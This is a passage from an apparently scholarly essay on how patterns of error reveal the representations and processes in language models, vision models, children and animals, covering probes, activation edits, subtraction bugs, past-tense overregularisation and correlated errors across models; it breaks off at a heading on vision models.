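If the verdict doesn't improve, that counts against the researcher's suggestion but doesn't refute it. The part of speech of "waltzes" may have nothing to do with the error. Or the later layers may get the same information from another activation that the edit didn't change, or decode it in a way that the probe doesn't capture. Researchers can narrow this down by repeating the edit at other layers. If the probe had given "noun" a probability of 0.95 from the start, there would have been little to correct,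 and the error would more probably come from how the later layers used an accurate activation.

The test also works when the truth is uncertain. In Harding's other example, a version of GPT-3 reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell, but when "he" replaces "she", it answers that the doctor was. One hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. The sentence doesn't specify the doctor's sex, so we might set the true distribution at 0.5 for each sex. If a probe assigns 0.9 to "male", the divergence is about 0.51 nats, and a correction would move the probe's output towards an even split. The answer should then depend less on the pronoun.

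The control condition can also help with the disjunction problem. If a classifier labels a coiled rope "snake", researchers could edit its activations so that the output of a "snake" probe moves towards "no snake" while the output of a "coiled outline" probe stays the same. If the label improves, that suggests the classifier has a state that distinguishes snakes from other coiled things, and that this state was wrong about the rope. Harding accepts that if no edit can change one probe's output without changing the other's, there may be no fact about which of the two properties the activations represent. Her criteria are not meant to settle a state's exact content.

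### Editing a game board

The best-known early experiments of this kind, from 2023, used Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on millions of lists of Othello moves. The lists contained only entries like "A4, E6, B3", with nothing about the rules or the board. Yetman reports that up to 99.99 per cent of the model's moves were legal, barely more than for a version trained without a quarter of the game tree.

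Researchers then looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square "black", "white" or "empty", and only non-linear probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and a linear probe was enough. The activations had encoded the board in a simple form, but by whose piece was on each square rather than by its color.

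Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board. At each layer, they added a vector to the residual stream (the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to) to change a piece from "yours" to "mine" or back. The model then predicted moves consistent with the edited board. This is strong evidence that the model uses the representation, since a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce just the moves that fit a board with one piece changed.

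Editing the model's internal board creates a misrepresentation. The activations then represent a position that doesn't match the moves played, and the model predicts moves that would be legal in that false position. In Harding's terms, the researchers moved the probe away from the truth, which is her test in reverse. They showed that a misrepresentation can cause a patterned error and what the pattern would look like, but not that the model's rare natural mistakes arise this way. Yetman adds that late in a game the model often computes its next move before the board, because by then almost any empty square is legal. A mistake at that stage could easily have another cause. The edits also don't show that the model's picture of the game is coherent as a whole, which matters for understanding.

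### Invented answers about familiar names

A more natural error occurs when a chatbot invents facts about someone instead of declining to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, traced the mechanism in one of the company's Claude models. They found that the model declines to answer by default, but a familiar name activates "known entity" features that switch this refusal off. (A feature here is a pattern in the activations that researchers can link to a recognisable property.) A review of the study gives the example of Michael Jordan, whose name activates these features. A name like that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may also be familiar enough to activate them even though the model lacks the facts it needs, in which case it makes something up.

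*Do I Know This Entity?* found similar states using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features. Some directions in the activations indicated whether the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Editing the activations along these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent attributes for unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused to answer.

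These results explain why the errors are systematic. They should cluster on names common enough to seem known but too rare for the model to have learned much about them. If the state means "I know about this person", it misrepresents what the model knows about Karpathy. But perhaps it only means "this name is familiar", which is true of Karpathy. In that case the state is accurate, and the error comes from the later layers, which treat familiarity as knowledge. Like the frog's signal for small dark things, the state usually goes together with what the system needs, but for Karpathy it occurs without the necessary knowledge.

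The edits in *Do I Know This Entity?* don't show which of these contents the state has. They caused errors the model would not otherwise have made, as the edits to the Othello board did. Harding's test would start with an answer the model had invented without interference. Researchers would shift the state towards "I can't recall facts about this person" while holding the familiarity probe's output fixed, and see whether the model declined to answer. If the two probes' outputs could only change together, "familiar name" would be the more cautious description of the content.

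### Wrong signs in mathematics

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied an error that depends on a single token. In a long calculation, a language model writes a minus instead of a plus, or the reverse, and then does everything else correctly. In one case, a single wrong sign led Qwen-2.5-72B to calculate the determinant of a 4×4 matrix (a number computed from its entries) as 323 instead of 83. The study covered five models and two tasks, determinants and integration by parts (a calculus method). For each solution, the researchers replayed the model's text up to the sign and measured or edited the activations there.

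They measured the "sign lead" at each layer, the score for the sign the model wrote minus the score for the other sign. On both tasks, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for at least 70 per cent of the errors in every model. The same layers also produced the correct signs. They then subtracted a "minus" direction from the activations at these layers. The table shows the results for determinants at the largest dose.

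| Model | Errors where the sign lead peaked late | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Minus signs broken in correct solutions | Plus signs broken in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 42% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

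Random edits of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs across both tasks, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit. In wrong solutions, most flips from the targeted edits corrected an error, although 9 of Llama's 42 made a correct sign wrong.

The edit removes minus signs whether they are right or wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction stands for "minus" and contains nothing that distinguishes a correct minus from a mistaken one. This doesn't count against misrepresentation. A state that means "snake" is the same whether it is applied to a snake or to a rope, and it is false in the second case only because the object is a rope. We should expect a state that means "minus" to have no internal mark of error either.

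The results from Qwen and Llama give better reasons for doubt. In Qwen, two late layers pushed towards minus even when the model was correctly writing a plus. Because this push stays the same whichever sign is right, it carries little or no information about the right sign and so fails Harding's information criterion. It is a bias, which another layer usually opposes when the answer should be plus. In Llama, by contrast, the last layers strengthened whichever sign the model already favoured. The two models make the same kind of systematic error, but a single account of misrepresentation wouldn't explain it in both.

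A late state may also be more like an instruction than a description. Yetman distinguishes states that are supposed to fit the world from states that the world is supposed to fit, such as plans and desires. If the state amounts to "write a minus" and the model writes one, the model has carried out the instruction, and the state isn't false. Harding's test can't distinguish descriptions from instructions near the output. Replacing a wrong answer with the right one just before the model writes it will always improve the output, so the improvement is little evidence of why the model was going to write the wrong one. A successful correction would be more informative at an earlier layer, for example to a state about the term's position in the matrix, which determines its sign.

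A correction can fail for reasons unrelated to content, as it did in Phi. Phi's sign lead peaked late more consistently than any other model's, yet almost none of its signs changed, apparently because about 15 layers all wrote the sign. On determinants, the median lead was 17.8 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), which makes the written sign roughly 50 million times as probable as the other. Even when the researchers adjusted the strength of the edit for each case, they flipped only about half of the signs. Someone who ran a single edit on Phi might wrongly conclude that the late layers had no part in the error.

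### What probes and edits can miss

A probe may extract information that the network never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, therefore recommends using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening.

A powerful probe may also learn to compute the property on its own, or memorise the answers. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it scored 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the random ones, for example, most of its success could be memorisation. If it scored only 55 per cent on the random ones, the activations would probably encode the property in an accessible form. Simple probes reduce the risk, but their failure is weaker evidence that the property isn't encoded. Yetman compares this to a scavenger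 hunt: if a child can follow the clues, so can an adult, but a child's failure doesn't show that an adult would fail.

A probe can also learn the wrong property. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of a LLaMA model. The probes did well until they were tested on negated versions of the same statements, where some did worse than chance. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the original statements. Researchers who used such a probe to "correct" an activation might not be moving it towards the truth.

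Systematic errors make misrepresentations harder to detect with a probe. Suppose BERT mistook every plural noun ending in "-es" for a verb. If researchers trained a probe on many of these nouns with their correct labels, the probe could learn to recognise their activations as a distinct group and label them "noun". It would then give the right answer for "waltzes" and hide BERT's mistake. Researchers can leave the suspect words out of the probe's training, but then they have to assume that what it learned from other words also applies to the suspect ones.

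Edits have their own trade-off between changing enough and not changing too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They edited BERT's activations for sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". They then checked the results with probes that had played no part in making the edits. An edit was complete if it fully changed the subject's number, for example from singular to plural, and selective if it left the other noun's number unchanged.

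None of the six methods was reliable at every layer. Canby and colleagues defined reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so a method must do well on both to score highly. For example, a method that scored 0.9 for completeness and 0.5 for selectivity would have a reliability of about 0.64. Methods that replaced one value with another did much better than methods that tried to erase the property. This result is more favorable to Harding's test of misrepresentation, which replaces a value, than to her test of use, which reduces information. But the experiments used one older model and a simple grammatical task, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

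Researchers can't control for every property either. Harding suggests training probes for each property that features in a plausible rival explanation, keeping the edit small, and comparing its side effects with those of random edits of the same size. These precautions are sensible but can't rule out a property that nobody has thought of. An edit may also produce an activation unlike any that occurs naturally, and Barez and colleagues warn that it can change behaviour through pathways that the network doesn't normally use. The output might then improve even though the original activation didn't misrepresent the property.

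Researchers can instead copy an activation from another sentence, which has the advantage that the network produces it naturally. But they then have to assume that the network represented the other sentence correctly, which is part of what they want to find out. Harding also points out that such an experiment shows what would have happened if the network had represented "waltzes" as it represents a word in a different sentence. This may differ from what would have happened if it had represented "waltzes" correctly.

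### An accurate map used backwards

Yetman accepts most of this approach but doesn't include misrepresentation among the conditions for representation. On his account, a state R of a system represents a feature if:

- R carries information about the feature;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances;
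- R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

These conditions are jointly sufficient, and Yetman leaves open whether they are all necessary. They refer to robust behaviour rather than success because, as the two Toronto examples show, a traveller can fail with an accurate map by holding it the wrong way round, and a driver can succeed with a map that is right only about the highways. For the same reason, Yetman argues, neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

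This is a good objection to Harding's claim that if we explain a network's behaviour in terms of representations, misrepresentation explains its failures. It is less damaging to her criterion, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. The traveller's map is accurate, but a printer could have put a street in the wrong place.

Harding could also reply that the map does misrepresent the city to this traveller. On her account, an activation misrepresents something when the later layers' interpretation of it is false. A traveller who holds the map upside down reads it as showing Lake Ontario north of the city, when the lake is to the south. Printing the map upside down would fix the problem, so changing the map improves the outcome, as her test requires.

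But a problem with this reply is that her probes would miss the error. They learn to extract the true layout from the map, so they would in effect read it the right way up and reveal no error. The same would happen with a network whose later layers consistently inverted an accurate activation. The network's errors would be perfectly systematic, but a probe of that activation would suggest that nothing was wrong.

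The obvious reply to the driver example is that representation is relative to a task. Correcting the side streets wouldn't improve a trip along the highways, so for that task the map doesn't misrepresent those streets. Yetman expects this reply and rejects it, arguing that a map should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city. It would also be strange if the map's errors existed only once the driver took an exit. A related problem arises when two mistakes cancel out. Correcting either one alone makes the output worse, so by Harding's definition neither is a misrepresentation.

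It therefore seems better to treat an improvement after a correction as evidence about what caused a particular error than as a definition of misrepresentation. If changing how BERT classifies "waltzes" at an early layer made BERT accept the sentence, while a probe's result for "danced" stayed the same, that would support the researcher's suggestion over the idea that "danced" was the problem. The cases of the driver and the cancelling mistakes show that a misrepresentation can fail the test, but a positive result would be just as informative about BERT.

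## How patterns of error are used to infer hidden processes

Researchers can use probes and edits only on a system whose activations they can read and change. Psychologists who study children and animals mostly have to work from behaviour, and so do outsiders who study a commercial model with private weights.

### One behaviour, many processes

Different processes can produce the same behaviour. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) call this the many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*.

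Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. As Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Hans gave correct answers even when his trainer was away, and an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Either arithmetic or reading faces could explain the correct answers, but only reading faces explained the failures.

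Taylor and colleagues distinguish success testing, which checks whether an animal or machine can solve a problem, from signature testing. Signature testing looks for an error signature, which is a pattern of mistakes, biases and limits that one hypothesised process predicts and its rivals do not.

*How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues, 2016) used this approach with New Caledonian crows. The crows could get a piece of meat by dropping a heavy object down a tube onto a platform, which then collapsed. In an earlier experiment, some crows that had only ever pushed the platform with their beaks began dropping stones on it without further training. Perhaps they understood that the platform needs force and that heavy falling objects supply it, or perhaps they had learned only that the platform gives way when something touches it. Neilands and colleagues offered twelve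 crows 15-gram blocks, which were heavy enough to collapse the platform, and 1-gram blocks, which were too light. Crows that understood force should prefer the heavy blocks, while crows that cared only about contact should ignore weight.

Only two crows dropped any blocks unprompted. One dropped a single light block and gave up, and the other dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones over ten trials. The researchers then taught stone-dropping to the crows that hadn't solved the task, and these crows chose the heavy block in 125 of 140 trials. So crows can tell the blocks apart and avoid the light ones. The error of dropping light blocks counts against the force account, although almost all the evidence comes from one bird. It does less to confirm the contact account, because a crow just playing with the blocks would ignore their weight too.

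A single pattern in performance rarely identifies the process behind it, so Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, recommend combining several patterns that rule out different alternative explanations. One pattern they describe is that pigeons distinguish two numbers faster and more accurately when the numbers are further apart. They take this as a sign that pigeons represent numbers in order. But pictures of four and five shapes also look more alike than pictures of four and nine, so an experiment would have to control for appearance.

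Bastos and Taylor also warn that animals can fail for mundane reasons. New Caledonian crows did badly on a test of self-control that required them to follow a human hand, but did about as well as great apes once they had practised watching hands.

In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi doubts that signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem, and argues that some good earlier studies already narrowed the hypotheses in much the same way. The method can only compare processes that somebody has thought of. The crow experiment could not show whether a third explanation that predicted the same indifference to weight was correct.

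### A pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger

School arithmetic is useful for studying how much a pattern of errors can establish, because the possible procedures are easy to write down. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted to explain why a pupil makes a mistake as well as identify it. They modelled systematic errors as the result of small changes to a correct procedure, and called these changes bugs.

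Suppose that a pupil gives these answers:

52 − 17 = 45, 63 − 28 = 45, 81 − 36 = 55.

The correct answers are 35, 35 and 45. The pupil seems to take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. In 52 − 17, this gives 7 − 2 = 5 in the units column and 5 − 1 = 4 in the tens column.

Bayes' rule tells us how far the answers should change our confidence in this diagnosis compared with a rival:

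odds after = odds before × P(answers | diagnosis) / P(answers | rival).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Let the rival be that the pupil writes digits at random. Suppose that a pupil with the bug writes each digit it predicts with a probability of 0.9, and that a random digit matches the prediction with a probability of 0.1. If we count only the tens digits, which are the wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is

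(0.9 / 0.1)³ = 9³ = 729.

If we first thought the bug was a hundred times less likely than random answers, we should now think it is about seven times more likely.

Hardly anyone, however, thinks that pupils write random digits. A more serious rival account is that the pupil has merely learned to associate pairs of digits with their differences. Seeing 7 and 2 prompts "5", and seeing 5 and 1 prompts "4", without the pupil thinking about which digit is smaller or what the digits stand for. This pupil would give the same three answers with the same probabilities, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answers give no reason to prefer either account.

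Another explanation, which is easy to miss, is that the pupil may add ten to the units digit but forget to take one from the tens column. In 52 − 17, the pupil would work out 12 − 7 = 5 and then 5 − 1 = 4, which also gives 45. The same happens in the other two problems, because the units digits differ by 5 in all three, and borrowing replaces that difference with 10 − 5, which is also 5.

A better problem is 52 − 18. It can separate the bug from mere association if the pupil learned the differences between digits from flash cards and the card for 8 and 2 was missing.

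| What the pupil does | 52 − 17 | 63 − 28 | 81 − 36 | 52 − 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts correctly | 35 | 35 | 45 | 34 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 45 | 45 | 55 | 46 |
| Borrows but doesn't reduce the tens | 45 | 45 | 55 | 44 |
| Associates digit pairs, with no card for 8 and 2 | 45 | 45 | 55 | 4 and a guess |

If the pupil answers 46, this one digit favours the bug over association by 0.9 to 0.1, or nine to one. But there are only 45 pairs of different digits, and a pupil who had memorised the answers to all of them would give the same answers as one with the bug on every ordinary problem. To tell the two apart, we would have to use a pair that the pupil hasn't memorised, for example by introducing a new digit A that is worth ten and asking for 52 − 1A. A pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger would answer 48, but one who relies on association would have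 no memorised answer for A and 2.

Correct answers can also help identify the process behind a pupil's errors. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) includes a test in which an AI system has to diagnose a pupil from eight subtraction problems. Always taking the smaller digit from the larger predicts all eight answers, including two correct ones on problems that need no borrowing. Carelessness wouldn't explain why the pupil is right exactly when no borrowing is needed. Trouble with zeros wouldn't explain all the errors, because three of the problems the pupil gets wrong contain no zero.

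Language models can also produce this bug on request. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), a model plays a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, and who does so again on the next problem even after the teacher has explained borrowing. According to *MalruleLib* (2026), a collection of executable mathematical misconceptions, real pupils' misconceptions are also stable and resist correction. A model that plays the part well would therefore reproduce both the errors and the resistance to correction, even though it may be able to subtract correctly.

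The errors that models make on their own can look quite different. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that pretrained open-source models had trouble when the answer was negative. Some added perfectly but got only about half of the comparable subtractions right. Further training on instructions raised subtraction accuracy to roughly the level of addition. A borrowing bug wouldn't predict trouble with negative answers in particular.

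Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, discusses older, smaller models that added three-digit numbers and got some of the digits right. He argues that someone who used the ordinary carrying method would make different mistakes, and suspects that the models had memorised examples. The errors are reasonable evidence against the carrying method but weaker evidence for memorisation, since the models could have added in some other way.

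### The child who says "goed"

The most important precedent for arguments about errors in neural networks concerns the English past tense. Many children say "went" at first, then sometimes "goed", and eventually only "went". They are unlikely to have copied "goed" from adults, so linguists took the error as proof that the child had learned a rule, "add -ed", and applied it too widely. In 1958, Jean Berko also found that young children could form the past tense of invented verbs, such as "rick".

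David Rumelhart and James McClelland challenged this argument in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986). They built a network that turned the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense, and no part of it contained the rule "add -ed". They first trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, of which 334 were regular. The network began to add "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, and later stopped making these errors, much as children do.

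Before this experiment, children seemed very unlikely to say "goed" without a rule, so the error was overwhelming evidence for one. The network produced errors of the same kind by association, which brought the likelihood ratio much closer to 1 but didn't show that children lack the rule.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that regular verbs had jumped from 20 to 80 per cent of the network's vocabulary just before its errors began. They argued that nothing similar happens to children. The network also represented a verb only by its sound, so it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although English has "rang" and "wrung". It also made some errors that are hard to imagine from a child, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

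"Membled" is a good example of a signature. A child who applied a rule might say "goed" but would have no reason to say "membled". A network that assembles words from overlapping fragments of sound could easily produce it. The objection is strong against Rumelhart and McClelland's network but weaker against association in general. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell argued in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Cognitive Science* (2018) that a newer network avoids most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms.

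Errors like "goed" are also uncommon. In *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992), Gary Marcus, Pinker and colleagues examined 11,521 irregular past-tense forms from the speech of 83 children. The median rate of these errors was only 2.5 per cent, although one boy, Abe, made them about 24 per cent of the time. The low median counts against the idea that children go through a stage in which the rule replaces the forms they have memorised. Marcus and colleagues proposed that a child knows "went" but sometimes fails to retrieve it, and then applies the rule to produce "goed". They found more errors on verbs that parents use less often, as this account predicts. But an associative network would also learn weaker connections for rarer verbs, so the finding is consistent with both explanations.

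### When does a mistake become systematic?

If a child says "goed" once in forty attempts, we can predict that the child's mistake will be to add "-ed", but not when the child will make it. Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a similar case in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in which a pupil has to copy the series 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If he occasionally writes a wrong number, we call the mistakes random. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we are tempted to say that he has misunderstood the task. Wittgenstein remarked that there is no sharp line between a random mistake and a systematic one.

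Part of the difficulty is that any finite list of mistakes fits some rule. Suppose a catalogue lists 100 bugs, and each predicts a different set of three tens digits for the subtraction problems above. Random digits have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching one particular bug, but a 1 in 10 chance of matching some bug in the catalogue. We therefore need more support for a diagnosis we choose after seeing the answers than for one we had in mind beforehand.

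Building on earlier work with Burton, Brown and VanLehn had used computer programs to analyse the work of thousands of pupils and produce a large catalogue of subtraction bugs. They called the catalogue an ad hoc theory "by design", because they had described the bugs in the most open-ended and powerful language they could find. They wanted a theory that would predict which bugs occur. Even a flexible catalogue doesn't fit every child. Orey and Burton (1992) reported in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs of this kind couldn't diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

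The best protection against fitting a rule after the fact is to predict new mistakes. A pupil who gets 52 − 17 wrong may have slipped, but if we predict the wrong answers 46, 27 and 38 to the next three problems and the pupil gives exactly those, a slip is no longer plausible. MalruleLib follows Brown and Burton in using bugs to predict mistakes, and writes each misconception as a program that generates answers to new problems.

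Even perfect predictions leave open whether a person is making mistakes in one operation or correctly performing another. Saul Kripke discussed this question in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where he criticised the theory that what people mean by "plus" depends on how they are disposed to answer addition problems. Kripke pointed out that people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as regularly forgetting to carry. We would normally say that people who do this mean addition and get it wrong. But if their dispositions determine what they mean, then they mean some other operation, which they perform correctly.

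A pupil who answers 45 to 52 − 17 might be subtracting badly, or might be correctly performing a different operation, taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Even the pupil's answers to every possible problem wouldn't tell us which. Considering what the pupil would answer if they made no mistakes doesn't help, because we would first have to know what counts as a mistake for them.

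This is similar to the problem of deciding whether a state means "snake" or "snake or rope", and it also applies to a trained network. The network's weights determine its output for any input, but a list of those outputs doesn't show which ones are errors. Other behaviour can help identify the errors. If the pupil adds 45 to 17, gets 62, and goes back to change the answer, that is some evidence that they were trying to subtract. A pupil who sees nothing wrong may have been following a different rule, or may not know that addition can check a subtraction.

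### Measuring whether two systems fail together

Researchers can also use errors to compare two systems. If both fail on the same items, they may be working in similar ways. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, which is how far two systems fail on the same items beyond what chance would predict from their accuracies. They used it to compare image classifiers with one another and with people.

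Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of the two systems. If their mistakes are independent, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong should be

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Call the share that researchers actually observe c_obs. Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

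For example, two systems that are each 80 per cent accurate would be expected to agree on 68 per cent of items by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they agree on 84 per cent, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 when the systems fail on exactly the same items and 0 when their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, make kappa easier to interpret by supposing that one system copies some of the other's responses and otherwise answers independently. If the two systems are equally accurate, kappa is the proportion of responses the first system copies, so kappa would be 0.5 if it copied half of them.

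Kappa is harder to interpret when two systems differ in accuracy. Suppose one system is 95 per cent accurate and the other 60 per cent. Even if the weaker system fails on every item that the stronger one gets wrong, they agree on only 65 per cent of the items. They would agree on 59 per cent by chance, so kappa can't exceed about 0.15. Estimates of kappa are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95 per cent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and many published differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

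Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors, measured by a high kappa, as necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. Similar errors are not sufficient because different methods can produce the same output, as the sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort always do. The claim that they are necessary seems right for systematic errors but too strong in general. Two pupils who both use the correct method and occasionally slip will have a kappa near 0, because their slips are independent. So will two people who both answer quiz questions from memory but have forgotten different facts.

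Kappa can also be positive when two systems' errors are related only through the difficulty of the items. Suppose half the items are so easy that both systems always get them right, and each system independently gets 60 per cent of the hard items right. Each is then 80 per cent accurate overall, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent. The systems actually agree on all the easy items and on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the hard ones, or 76 per cent of the total. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

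### Shared failures and shared wrong answers

Kappa is calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong. If two language models miss the same 20 questions out of 100 but never choose the same wrong option, kappa is 1, even though the models may have different misconceptions. Similarly, two pupils who answer 45 and 25 to 52 − 17 are both wrong, but the bug that explains 45 doesn't explain 25.

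Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are on multiple-choice questions. It takes the probability that the models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options, and corrects for the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

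*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test results, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even when their companies and architectures were different.

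Models can choose the same wrong answers more often than chance for several reasons besides a shared way of processing questions. For example, writers of multiple-choice questions often include a wrong option meant to be tempting. Suppose each question has three wrong options, and the tempting one attracts 70 per cent of wrong answers and the others 15 per cent each. Two independent models would then choose the same wrong option on about 54 per cent of the questions they both got wrong (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), compared with 33 per cent if the three options were equally tempting.

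Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, and they matter more as models improve. If the key is wrong on 3 of 100 questions, two models that answer every question correctly will appear to make the same 3 errors.

A preference for certain answer letters can also produce patterns of error. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they might if the questions required the same knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill came from this letter preference. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter and not the question. The pattern also depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

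### Correlated errors in 2026

Several studies from 2026 found strongly correlated errors in practical tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3 per cent accurate, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The paper calls these errors shared misconceptions, often caused by an attractive wrong option. But models could choose the same attractive option without any false belief about Colombian law, for instance if its wording resembles that of many correct legal answers.

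*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two replies is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading judges from different companies had a mean correlation of 0.42, about as high as the 0.40 between different Gemini models from Google. Between a leading judge and one with openly available weights, the correlation was only 0.07. Part of this gap may be due to the leading judges' higher accuracy, since a difference in accuracy limits how strongly two sets of errors can correlate, but the experiment did not identify the cause.

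Forecasting errors correlate even more strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it gives for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when something happens that every forecaster considered unlikely, they are all wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, so the models probably have something more in common.

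A single model can also repeat an error for reasons that have little to do with the subject. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered the same question 50 times. On 77 per cent of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time, and 48 per cent of those repeated answers were wrong. Reordering the options showed that part of this consistency came from their position. Some consistent errors did recur across companies, with GPT models and two smaller Claude models choosing the same wrong answers more often than chance predicted, but Ding describes that comparison as exploratory.

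Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did more to correct for tempting wrong options. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same questions to estimate how often two independent models would share a wrong answer. They then calculated a version of kappa from how much the pair's actual rate exceeded this estimate. This removes the effect of options that tempt every model. But if all 38 models had the same misconception, the method would count the resulting shared errors as chance, so it can detect only what two models share beyond what the rest share.

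They also tried to infer something about the models' hidden processes from ordinary text. Each model wrote 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and a compression program measured how much two models' replies had in common. If C(x) is the compressed length of a text x, the distance between two texts is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)),

where xy is one text followed by the other. When the texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. For example, if the texts compress to 100 and 120 units separately and to 180 together, the distance is (180 − 100) / 120, or about 0.67. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that they could predict from randomly shuffled versions of the replies, so that what remained depended on the order of the characters.

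The 20% of model pairs with the most similar writing had a mean kappa of 0.167 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.086 for the 20% with the least similar writing. Similarity in the meaning of the replies made almost no difference. After adjusting for meaning and accuracy, the average rank correlation between distance in writing and shared failure was −0.22. This modest association had the same sign on all ten benchmarks, none of which was used to measure distance. It suggests that models that write alike tend to fail alike for the same underlying reason. Tieman and Markou say that their method doesn't recover what a model computes, and shared training data could explain the result just as well as a shared way of solving problems.

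Sometimes shared errors are much stronger evidence of a common origin. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. Tempting wrong answers could hardly explain such close agreement over thousands of questions, so one model probably derives from the other, or both derive from a third. But that conclusion would be just as reasonable if both models were look-up tables.

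## Errors of vision models that take one thing for another

Shared errors can show that two models have a common origin without showing what either one computes. Vision researchers can often learn more from a single error, because they can edit a picture so that two cues suggest different answers.

### Texture in place of shape

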